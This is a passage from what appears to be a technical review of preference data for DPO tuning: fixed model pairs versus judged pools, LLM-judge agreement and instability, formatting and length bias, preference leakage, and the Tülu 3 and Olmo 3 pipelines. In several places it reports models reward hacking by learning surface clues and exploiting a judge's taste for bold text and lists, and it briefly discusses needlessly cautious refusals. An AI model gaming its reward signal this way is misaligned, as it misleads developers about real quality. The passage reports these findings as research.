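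Length can't be the main reason. The OLMo pairs have almost no length clue, yet they did worse than the Qwen pairs, which have a strong one. To look for other clues, Curci and colleagues recorded 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the symbols around a final answer, in responses to school maths problems. They trained a simple classifier to tell chosen from rejected responses using these features alone, and tested two pairs of writers. The probability that the classifier rated a random chosen response above a random rejected one was 83% for an OLMo pair and 100% for the other pair, which was an extreme case. They don't report this figure for the original pool, so it isn't clear how unusual 83% is.

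The training records also suggest this. Models learned to rank the fixed pairs correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the original pairs, but did no better on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models satisfied the training formula by picking up surface clues. The records are consistent with that but don't prove it, since they would look much the same if an inconsistent judge had made the original labels harder to predict.

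The team increased the number of writers instead of removing the style clues directly, because the clues vary from subject to subject. The next table shows changes in the average score on seven benchmarks for four finished chat models.

| Student | One fixed pair (average of five) | Mostly the same writers, mixed | Nine writers in three tiers | Original pool with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 1.5B | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
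| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen 1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine writers came from different model families, so size was no longer a good guide to quality. The team sorted them into three tiers by benchmark score and always chose the response from the higher tier, so a middle-tier model's response could be either chosen or rejected. Three of the four students improved, recovering between a sixth and two-fifths of the difference between a fixed pair and the judged pool.

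The nine-writer version also changed who the writers were and how the team ranked them. The column for mixed writers is a cleaner test of variety, and its gains never exceeded 0.4 points. However, large models still wrote every chosen response and small ones every rejected response, so mixing writers could remove only part of the clue. The experiment supports the idea that variety helps but doesn't explain most of the judged pool's advantage.

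### Do the findings really conflict?

The studies differ in what they trained, how they labelled the pairs and what they measured.

| Study | Models tuned | Writers and labels | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu 3 SFT 8B | Many writers; a reward model scores every response | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu 3 SFT 8B, OLMo 2 SFT 7B, finished Llama models | Mostly fixed pairs; the larger model is chosen | Average of 8 or 11 benchmarks |
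| Lee and colleagues | Nemotron 8B | Fixed pairs, or one writer with checked answers | Mathematics, science and code |
| Curci and colleagues | OLMo 2 SFT 1B, six finished chat models | Fixed pairs; the larger model is chosen | Average of 4 or 7 benchmarks, without AlpacaEval |

Much of the disagreement about the quality of chosen responses disappears on closer inspection. Pan and colleagues and Geng and colleagues tuned the same model, which scored 36.5% on AlpacaEval 2 with Pan's best tier of chosen responses and 36.1% with Geng's Qwen 2.5 3B responses. The two teams generated their test answers differently, so the match may be partly luck. Still, responses that count as weak in one paper may count as good in the other. Pan's team built its six datasets from UltraFeedback's original responses, which came from models older than Qwen 2.5 3B. If many of those responses were worse than the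 student model's own, improving them should help, according to both papers. Scoring both sets of responses with the same reward model would settle this, but neither team did so.

The choice of measure exaggerates the remaining difference. The largest effect of chosen quality in the six datasets, a gain of 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, would add only 0.8 points to an average of 11 benchmarks. Both teams also find diminishing returns from widening the gap. Pan's narrow gaps may already have been wide enough, although Pan's reward scores can't be compared with GPT-4o's five-point scale.

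The studies also used different training settings. Pan and colleagues used ordinary DPO with β = 0.1. Geng and colleagues, like Curci and colleagues, divided each response's score by its length in tokens and used β values of 5 or 10. For a 500-token response, these equal a β of 0.01 or 0.02 in the ordinary formula, which lets a model move much further from its starting point. None of the studies tested whether this difference changes the relative importance of quality and gap.

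Geng's and Curci's results partly conflict. Both teams found gains of similar size on finished chat models. Weak pairs added 0.4 to 1.2 points in Geng's tests, and the fixed pairs added 0.1 to 0.8 on average in Curci's. Curci's team also showed that a judged pool usually did better on such models. Geng's team made that comparison only for SFT models.

The results for SFT models are hard to reconcile. Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and its average score rose from 50.0 to 55.0. The judged data raised it to 54.8. In Curci's study, OLMo 2 1B gained nothing from a fixed pair, and the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain why. On the four types of test that both studies used for OLMo models, Geng's fixed pair added 6.1 points and the judged data added 7.0. The corresponding changes in Curci's study were −0.1 and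 4.8 points.

The student's size is one possible explanation. A model with 1 billion parameters may learn formatting more easily than reasoning. Melikidze and colleagues' results make this more plausible. When they tuned Tülu 3 SFT 8B, pairs from Qwen 3 32B and 0.6B gave them their best chat model, whereas pairs from the same two models added only 0.67 points to OLMo 2 1B. But Melikidze and colleagues' average includes AlpacaEval, where DPO gains tend to be largest, so the contrast is probably smaller than it looks.

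In three of Curci's five pairs, the model that wrote the rejected responses is better than the student, OLMo 2 1B SFT. That model is the finished version of the student in the two OLMo pairs and Gemma 2 9B in the third. These three pairs lowered the student's average, like the strong pairs that did harm in Geng's study. The other two pairs, whose rejected responses came from Qwen 3 0.6B, raised it slightly. This pattern doesn't carry over to the other students. Mistral 7B did best with the Gemma pair, whose rejected responses came from a model much stronger than Mistral.

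The two studies may also have differed in the surface clues that separate chosen from rejected responses. In Geng's best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777, perhaps because the smaller model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit. Learning to avoid such repetition doesn't harm a model. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, and in their Qwen pairs the chosen response was usually longer. Nobody has run Curci and colleagues' style classifier on Geng's data.

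Learning rate probably matters less for this disagreement. Curci and colleagues found that fixed pairs needed much lower rates than the judged data, but they didn't try low enough rates in some early runs on the chat models. They searched a wider range in later runs, which seem to include those on OLMo 2 1B.

Curci and colleagues never paired chosen responses from Qwen 2.5 3B with rejected ones from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the combination that worked best for Geng's team, and Geng's team never tuned a student as small as OLMo 2 1B. Training both OLMo models on both teams' pairs, with the same settings and tests, would show whether the student or the models that wrote the responses explain the different results. Until someone runs that experiment, a developer can treat a fixed pair of models as a cheap first attempt, particularly for an SFT model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compare it with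 a judged sample before relying on it. The developers of Olmo 3 combined fixed-pair and judged data.

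## What does a model pick up from whoever judged the pairs?

Curci and colleagues found that training usually produced better models when a judge rated a pool of responses than when the responses came from a fixed pair of models. A judge can reward a good response whichever model wrote it, but it can also reward length, bold text or a familiar style. DPO trains a model to write more like the chosen response whatever the reason for the choice, so the model picks up some of the judge's stylistic preferences along with its standards of quality.

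### Four kinds of judge

| Judge | What it can assess | Cost per label | Same verdict a second time? | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Anything they have the time and knowledge to check | Highest | Not always, and people often disagree with each other | Trusting fluent text, skipping fact checks |
| Prompted language model | Anything in the text, against written criteria | Usually cents | Mostly | Favouring length, formatting, the first position or related models |
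| Trained reward model | Whatever its training pairs taught it to notice | Very low | Yes | Shortcuts learned from those pairs |
| Program | Only what its rule tests | Almost nothing | Yes | Ignoring everything else, failing correct answers in an unexpected format |

Scoring the Tülu 3 data with GPT-4o cost $10,000, or roughly 4 cents per prompt. Judging with a program costs less and is more reliable on arithmetic. A reward model always gives the same judgment on the same pair, so it also repeats its mistakes.

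Developers can change a prompted model's standards by editing a sentence in its prompt, but those standards can also be inconsistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, a 2025 paper, found that judges' criteria change from one pair of answers to the next, even when the question stays the same. Having the judge write a rubric once per question and reuse it substantially reduced the problem.

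### How often judges and people agree

Raw agreement can flatter a judge. Two judges who each answer "yes" 90% of the time will agree on 82% of items by luck. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

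*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared two models' judgements with the majority of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their κ values were 0.44 and 0.27. Solving the κ formula for $p_e$ gives chance agreement of 56% for GPT-5 and 64% for Gemini, so Gemini probably got more of its matches by favouring the more common answer.

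Other papers report agreement on very different tasks. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) checks whether a response breaks a given rule, and *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) evaluates suggestions for improving software. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compares replies in dementia care, and *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares how persuasive arguments are.

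| Task | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violations | 86.7%, κ = 0.71 | 88.9%, κ = 0.76 |
| Software suggestions, GPT-5.4 | κ = 0.48 | κ = 0.72 |
| Software suggestions, GPT-5.5 | κ = 0.59 | κ = 0.72 |
| Dementia care | 81.3% with the majority, κ = 0.64 | – |
| Persuasiveness | 72.0% with the majority | 56.0% |

GPT-5.4 had a κ of only 0.40 on the software suggestions, with a false positive rate of 43%. Adding one sentence to its prompt asking for conservative judgments raised κ to 0.48, so the wording of a judge's prompt is part of a dataset's provenance.

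The last row doesn't by itself show that the judge is better than a person, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's opinion. *STATe-of-Thoughts* ran a fairer test that left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the judge with everyone else. The judge did at least as well as the person left out in 84.1% of comparisons.

Disagreement among people doesn't always explain why a judge's ratings differ from theirs. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated 300 responses, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.967. A judge that departs substantially from ratings this consistent is probably wrong.

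Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that a judge is right, because people and models can share mistakes. HH's workers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work, and a judge that preferred the same links would agree with them. Average agreement also doesn't show which pairs a judge gets wrong. Suppose two judges are each right 85% of the time. One makes mistakes at random, so the better response still wins by nearly 6 to 1 in every kind of pair. The other makes all its mistakes on pairs where the worse response has a bulleted list, so it teaches the model a bad habit of using lists.

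### Verdicts that change

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine leading models on 14 judging tasks, such as deciding whether a reply was safe. Repeating the question, adding random characters to the prompt or reversing the order of two arguments changed 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. The researchers deliberately chose difficult items, so typical rates may be lower. Judges differed more in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), where on a rerun a Claude Haiku model changed as few as 0.13% of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to 9.71%.

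Benchmark averages can conceal this instability. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, without changing anything. The outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts, but the overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two models compared were almost equally good, so 21.2% is probably a high figure. Still, the instability matters more for a preference dataset, which uses every verdict, than for a benchmark, which uses only the average.

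In *Jagged Judges*, the judges changed 19 to 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task, when the researchers kept telling them that three independent reviewers disagreed. When a second model argued with the judges and adapted its arguments, they changed 62 to 91%. Most of these changes were away from the correct answer. But labelling pipelines rarely include this kind of argument, so the 2 to 9% range is more relevant to preference data. A response that cites invented experts might have a similar effect, but the study didn't test this.

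A developer can easily check a judge's verdicts by asking for each comparison with the responses in both orders and discarding verdicts that conflict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most judges favoured whichever response came first, and only GPT-4 gave consistent results more than 60% of the time. Asking several models may be better than asking one repeatedly. In the Meta study, disagreement among the nine judges predicted which verdicts would change under pressure (average rank correlation 0.59) better than one judge's inconsistency across repeats did (0.42).

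### How a taste for bold text becomes a habit

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) traced formatting preferences from the judge to the tuned model. For each feature, such as bold text, they made 200 pairs with the same content by removing the feature from responses that contained it. A judge with no formatting preference would pick the formatted version half the time.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Links |
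|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 87.3% |
| FsfairX, a reward model | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 64.5% |
| OffsetBias, FsfairX retrained to reduce other biases | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 62.0% |
| ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several aspects | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 27.0% |

Some preference for bold text is reasonable because it can make a response easier to read, but a 98% preference regardless of content is harder to defend. Fixing one bias can also worsen another, as the retrained model became more biased towards lists.

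Judges' tastes, such as a preference for longer responses, show up in the pairs. In UltraFeedback, chosen responses average 198 words, 13% more than the 175 for rejected ones. The difference is 20% for human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots, and 36% for GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference is smaller in UltraFeedback because GPT-4 scored four specific aspects instead of general quality.

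These datasets contain different responses, so the figures don't show whether GPT-4 favors longer responses more than people do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) provides a better comparison, because two models rejudged about 50,000 pairs that Chatbot Arena users had already judged. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 10.8 percentage points higher when users judged, 5.8 points higher when GPT-4o did and 13.5 points higher when Llama 3 70B did. Replacing people with a model can therefore strengthen or weaken length bias, depending on the model.

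DPO can turn a small difference between chosen and rejected responses into a large change in the model's behaviour. Suppose 30% of chosen responses and 27% of rejected ones contain bold text, and the reference model uses it in 28% of its responses. At β = 0.1, the frequency formula gives an ideal model that uses bold text in 63% of its responses. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, but it still increases the use of bold text.

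To test this, Zhang and colleagues first removed every response with bold text or lists from a version of UltraFeedback. They then added a few hundred pairs biased toward bold text, 0.7% of the total, and trained a reward model. Its preference for bold text rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. In a separate run with pairs biased toward lists, the model's preference for lists rose from 51.0% to 77.5%.

Next, they had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, ranked them with these reward models, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The tuned models used more bold text and lists than the original, even when the reward model was trained without biased pairs. Adding pairs that favoured bold text led to more bold text.

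Sampling new responses during training made the formatting habit stronger. After one round of DPO on 20,000 prompts, a model used about as much formatting as one trained once on all 60,000, and after three such rounds it used much more. PPO also produced more formatting than offline DPO. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model repeatedly finding responses that exploit the judge. However, they also updated the reference model each round, which by itself lets changes add up, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of new samples.

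### Favour towards related models

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges favour models trained on data those judges generated. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Two of the original models then compared the two copies trained on their answers.

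The leakage score measures how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's excess of 10 points is 20% of that. The score is the average of these percentages for the two judges. It was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so the bias doesn't affect every pair of judges.

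In that test, the students had imitated the judges' own writing. The researchers also ran SFT on answers written by people, followed by DPO in which GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled the pairs. Leakage fell to 5.2%, or 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2 alone. A judge's tastes seem to pass to a student much more weakly through its labels than through its writing, but this result comes from one student model and one pair of judges.

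The judges couldn't reliably recognise their students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. The answers therefore carried a recognisable style. In another test with GPT and Gemini judges, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic habits cut leakage from 17.5% to 9.0%.

### Why the same judge overstates progress

If the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the finished model, its mistakes count as improvements. Suppose training raises a model's use of lists from 20% to 80% of its responses without changing their content. GPT-4 Turbo picked the version with a list in about 76% of otherwise identical pairs. If the old and new models use lists independently, the chance that only the new response has one is 64%, and the chance that only the old one does is 4%. The new model's expected win rate is then

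$$0.64 \times 0.76 + 0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.04 \times 0.24 \approx 66\%$$

A developer could easily mistake this for a large gain in quality. Something similar may have happened with Ivison and colleagues' PPO models, which improved on AlpacaEval 2 but got worse at mathematics.

Evaluating a model with a judge from another company removes only the biases that this judge doesn't share with the one that labeled the training pairs. Correcting for length doesn't remove a preference for bold text. Tests scored by a program and blind comparisons by people are better checks to add, because their errors are less likely to match those of the judge that labeled the pairs.

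### Cleaning labels and correcting reward models

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The most reliable method used six public reward models and removed a pair if most of them preferred the rejected response. For each method, Yeh and Li trained Llama 3 8B with SFT on the chosen responses and then with DPO. The table shows how a separate reward model scored the results.

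| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove by majority vote | Swap labels by majority vote | Remove by GPT-4o's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 | 5.66 |

On all four datasets, removing suspicious pairs worked better than swapping their labels. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspicious pairs in HelpSteer2 and found that many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a vague question. Swapping the labels doesn't fix a bad prompt, and it spoils any label that was right. The Skywork team improved a reward model by swapping labels, but only after a much more elaborate check.

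A reward model may prefer data that other reward models have cleaned. The second measure was how often GPT-4o judged that the model trained on cleaned data won or tied against the one trained on the original data. Majority-vote removal scored 65 to 77%. But two equally good models would score above 50% because ties count as successes, so these figures also overstate the benefit.

To reduce formatting bias, Zhang and colleagues deleted every pair with bold text or lists, which removed 57% of their data. Their reward model's preference for bold text fell from 89.0% to 49.0%, but its accuracy on difficult chat comparisons also fell, from 71.4% to 64.4%. They did better by training the reward model to score quality and formatting separately, with a penalty when the quality score correlated with the amount of formatting. This reduced the preference for bold text to 50.5% and for lists to 53.0%,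 with 72.8% accuracy on the difficult comparisons. These results are for the reward model, not for a language model tuned with it. Developers can also control such features when they build the pairs, as Olmo 3's team did with length.

### Weak judges that know when they are unsure

A judge doesn't have to be large to be useful. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, a model with at most 0.5 billion parameters learns from 30% of a dataset's labels and then labels the rest. Each new pair gets a weight in the DPO loss of

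$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_w - r_l) - 1$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the small model's scores for the chosen and rejected responses. A lead of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a lead of 2 gives 0.76, so uncertain pairs have little influence.

The small judges agreed with HH's labels only about 63% of the time, the same rate as Anthropic's own researchers. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the method beat ordinary DPO trained on all the human labels. On the full HH set, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 75.2% with the weighted labels and 72.7% with the human ones. This may be because the small judges learn the broad pattern in noisy labels without copying individual mistakes, and the weights favour the clearest pairs.

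The size of the gain is open to doubt. The score is how often a reward model rates the tuned model's response above the SFT model's. Each method's SFT model learned from the responses that method's own judge had chosen, so the baselines differed and one may have been easier to beat. Each result also comes from a single run. The paper calls UltraFeedback's labels human as well, but GPT-4 made them, so its results on that dataset are not evidence about replacing human judges.

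### Whose preferences does the model learn?

Refusals show how much the choice of judge can matter. Pasch found 2,655 responses in the Chatbot Arena data in which a model refused a request on ethical grounds.

| Outcome for ethical refusals | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 8% | 31% | 27% |
| Tie | 41% | 19% | 15% |
| Loss | 51% | 50% | 58% |
| Score, counting a tie as half a win | 28.5% | 40.5% | 34.5% |

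The models picked refusals as winners more than three times as often as users did. But users also declared many more ties, and refusals lost about as often with GPT-4o as with users. If ties count as half a win, the difference is smaller but still clear. For GPT-4o, it seems to be specific to refusals on ethical grounds. After controlling for length and other features, GPT-4o and users penalised refusals on technical grounds equally, by about 20 points. Pasch takes no position on which verdicts are right, since some refusals protect people and others are needlessly cautious.

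People don't all share the same preferences either. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a small neural network to find features that distinguish the two responses in a pair, then measured how each feature affected the win rate, controlling for length. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points, whereas in HH, complying with violent or illegal requests lowered it by 14 points. Reddit users liked jokes and slang, but HH's annotators didn't. Combining such datasets can therefore train a model on contradictory preferences.

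Movva and colleagues also relabelled LMArena pairs in which users had preferred harmful answers to refusals. This raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance. The correction is useful if the developer is right about which answers are harmful, but it overrules the users whose preferences the dataset was supposed to represent.

A tuned model's behavior can depend on which group of people judged the pairs. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them 27.9% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did. Models tuned on different groups' preferences behaved differently.

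A large and varied group of annotators can represent more people than one company's rubric and reveal disagreements that a single judge would hide. But ordinary DPO doesn't preserve those disagreements. If 60% of annotators prefer a direct answer and 40% a cautious one, the odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the ideal model multiplies its original ratio of direct to cautious answers by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that originally gave both answers equally often would then give the cautious one less than 2% of the time. Recruiting more annotators in the same proportions wouldn't change this. A developer would have to keep the groups' labels separate or let users choose.

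If a developer publishes a written rubric, anyone can read it and object to it. A rubric can also require behaviour that users tend to vote against, such as refusing dangerous requests. But the judge still has to decide how much each rule matters. *Moral Orientation and Calibration* points out that a judge can differ from people either by considering different moral issues or by giving the same issues different weights. Two judges could both value honesty and kindness, for example, and still disagree about whether to tell someone that their novel is bad. A published rubric wouldn't reveal that difference unless it explained how to settle such conflicts.

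The evidence is weakest on whether a model picks up the opinions of whoever judged the pairs. The AlpacaFarm comparison described earlier found little difference between human and GPT-4 labels, but it measured skills and safety, not views on politics or morality. The refusal results show that people and models label the same pairs differently, but Pasch didn't train models on the two sets of labels. A direct test would be to have a broad group of people and a model with a rubric label the same pairs, tune one model on each set of labels, and compare the two tuned models' answers to contested questions.

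## How do documented production pipelines choose their preference data?

Most of the experiments so far change one thing at a time, such as the judge or the writers. Developers releasing a chat model have to choose the prompts, writers, judge and pairing rule together, and they care about the model's quality after every later stage of training. The Allen Institute for AI documents these choices in unusual detail because it publishes the data and training code for its models. Its Olmo 3 came out about a year after its Tülu 3 and used quite different preference data.

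### Tülu 3: UltraFeedback's method on more prompts

The institute built Tülu 3 on Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and aimed to beat Meta's own chat versions. In *Tülu 3*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the launch, Lambert complains that open developers had relied for too long on UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 prompts. The team kept UltraFeedback's method, including the random choice of the rejected response, but used GPT-4o as the judge and several times as many prompts. Some prompts came from the SFT data, some came from the same sources but had not been used in SFT, and others came from UltraFeedback, with its TruthfulQA questions removed. For many prompts, the team added responses from the Tülu 3 SFT model to those from the pool of other models.

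The teaching slides *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) count 22 models in the pool, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct. The final mixtures for the two model sizes differ in two of their eight parts.

| Prompts | Pairs | In the 8B mixture | In the 70B mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| From SFT, other models' responses only | 96,911 | Yes | Yes |
| From SFT, with the SFT model's responses | 19,444 | Yes | Yes |
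| With exact requirements added | 65,530 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, with exact requirements | 10,792 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, seen in SFT | 17,207 | Yes | Yes |
| WildChat, unseen | 82,783 | No | Yes |
| UltraFeedback, cleaned | 41,635 | Yes | Yes |
| Written for invented personas, with exact requirements | 19,890 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 271,409 | 334,302 |

The SFT model's responses were among the candidates for five of the seven parts of the 8B mixture, or about 57% of its pairs. This is an upper limit on the on-policy share, because a pair contains the SFT model's response only if the scores and the random draw select it. As with the goldfish poems, the rejected response for a persona prompt answers a version of the prompt with one requirement relaxed, so nobody has to judge the pair.

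### The two preference datasets for Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The Think models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, while the Instruct models answer directly. Both go through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, but with different preference data.

| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
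| Prompts | 200,000 | 259,922 |
| Of these, from UltraFeedback | 32,778 | 22,303 |
| Fixed pair of writers | Qwen 3 32B over Qwen 3 0.6B, with reasoning | The same models, without reasoning |
| Judged pairs | None | A pool of models, judged by a GPT model |
| Conversations with several turns | None | 10,000 |
| Limit on length differences | None | 100 tokens, for chat and conversations |

The Think data uses responses from a fixed pair of models, partly because UltraFeedback's method needs a varied pool of models and few open models at the time showed their full reasoning.

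Ettinger and colleagues trained a development version of the 7-billion-parameter Think model on the chosen responses in two ways to find out whether those responses were useful by themselves. AIME is a difficult mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. The average covers ten benchmarks.

| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer of chosen responses, Qwen 3 32B | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 87.4 |
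| Writer of rejected responses, Qwen 3 0.6B | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 62.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 79.7 |
| After more SFT, on the chosen responses | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 76.0 |
| After DPO on the pairs | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 75.2 |

Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered every score, while DPO on pairs with the same chosen responses raised the average by 2.6 points. The delta learning hypothesis predicts this pattern. However, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B, which scores 13 points higher than the student, so this isn't a case of learning from weak models.

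Surprisingly, imitating a better model did harm, and Ettinger and colleagues suggest this was because the chosen responses were worse than the student's earlier SFT data. This is plausible because the team had checked much of the SFT data, for example by running code against tests and keeping only responses that met exact requirements. For the preference data, they filtered the chosen responses by topic and for mentions of other models, but left the rejected ones unfiltered, hoping their mistakes would provide a useful contrast.

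### Why a better judge and newer writers did not help at first

For the Instruct model, the team first tried to update the judged data from Olmo 2, the previous generation, which followed UltraFeedback's method. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and used newer models to write the responses. The next table shows the results of tuning a 7-billion-parameter development model on this data and on later versions. The average covers nine benchmarks, and the last column gives the average without AlpacaEval 2. BigBenchHard is a collection of reasoning puzzles.

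| Preference data | Average | MATH | IFEval | BigBenchHard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 83.2 | 47.7 | 23.8 | 55.4 |
| Olmo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 84.5 | 55.6 | 35.2 | 58.1 |
| New judge and writers | 55.4 | 72.2 | 80.8 | 51.2 | 47.5 | 56.4 |
| Also with weak writers in every set | 56.3 | 71.6 | 81.9 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 57.8 |
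| Also with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 82.3 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 58.7 |
| Fixed pair of Qwen models only | 57.6 | 79.1 | 78.6 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 59.0 |
| Fixed pair and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 83.0 | 66.9 | 49.8 | 61.7 |

The data from the new judge and writers hardly changed the average score, because a 12-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 offset an average loss of 1.7 points on the other eight benchmarks.

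Ettinger and colleagues attribute the small gap between chosen and rejected responses to the quality of the new models that generate them. Suppose four strong models' responses score 4.8, 4.7, 4.6 and 4.6. If the best is chosen and one of the others is rejected at random, the average gap is only 0.17 points. Replacing the last response with a weak one that scores 2.0 widens the average gap to 1.03, and always rejecting the worst response then widens it to 2.8. The team made both changes, and each widened the average gap in the real data by about a point.

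Adding weak writers may have helped by widening the gap between the chosen and rejected responses. It may also have helped by keeping the student from learning to avoid good behaviour in the rejected responses, which Geng and colleagues suspected was happening when pairs from two large Qwen models made their student worse. The experiment can't separate these explanations because adding weak writers does both.

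Ettinger and colleagues write that the repaired data significantly outperformed the Olmo 2 data. Its average score was 1.9 points higher, but only 0.7 points higher without AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge rates chat responses. Repairing the judged pairs alone therefore did little for developers who don't care about that rating.

Combining the judged pairs with pairs from the two fixed Qwen models helped more. The Qwen pairs were much better for mathematics but lowered the model's IFEval score by 4.6 points, and adding the judged pairs recovered nearly all of that loss. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of data teach different things. The size of the benefit is less certain, because 1.9 of the 2.8 points that the combination added to the average came from BigBenchHard, where neither kind of data did nearly as well by itself.

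### Choosing prompts, size and length

The Instruct team began with 100,000 prompts drawn almost evenly from their sources. They capped WildChat at 35%, explaining in a footnote that anyone who had read WildChat prompts for a month would do the same. They then either removed one subject at a time or trained on 50,000 general pairs plus 50,000 from a single subject.

The results were hard to interpret. For example, adding code prompts made the model worse at code. A prompt's subject doesn't determine how its two responses differ, so a pair about programming may mostly teach tone or formatting. The team eventually made nine mixtures by hand and kept the one that performed best. It beat the even mixture, though the highest of nine scores usually overstates a mixture's quality somewhat.

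The best number of pairs also depended on the task. With pairs from the two Qwen models, scores on AlpacaEval 2 and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. Scores on AIME 2024 were still rising at that size. The team therefore tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate.

Tülu 3's preference data had about 30% as many prompts as its SFT data. At its launch, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that the two would eventually be about the same size. The share instead fell to 12% for Olmo 3 Instruct, which used 260,000 prompts for preference data and 2.15 million for SFT, and was 9% for the 7-billion-parameter Think model.

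Multi-turn conversations make up 4% of the Instruct data. Half of them extend a Tülu 3 prompt with follow-up requests written by a model. The other half add related questions or rewordings of the prompt as earlier turns. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the last reply, so a good early reply can't make up for a bad later one. The replies come either from GPT-4o (chosen) and GPT-3.5 (rejected) or from the two Qwen models.

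Both methods of making pairs favoured long responses. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the Qwen pairs. The team removed chat pairs and conversations whose two responses differed in length by more than 100 tokens, but did not apply this limit to the mathematics and code pairs.

Length control made the tuned model's responses much shorter and lowered its scores on AIME and MATH. The team still preferred this model to the wordier one when they tested it by hand, and after reinforcement learning it also scored higher on benchmarks. They suspect this is because the 7-billion-parameter model was limited to 8,000 tokens per response during that stage, and a model that uses fewer tokens to reach the same point can get further within the limit. Reinforcement learning was also more stable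 when it started from the model with shorter responses.

### Preference tuning beside reinforcement learning

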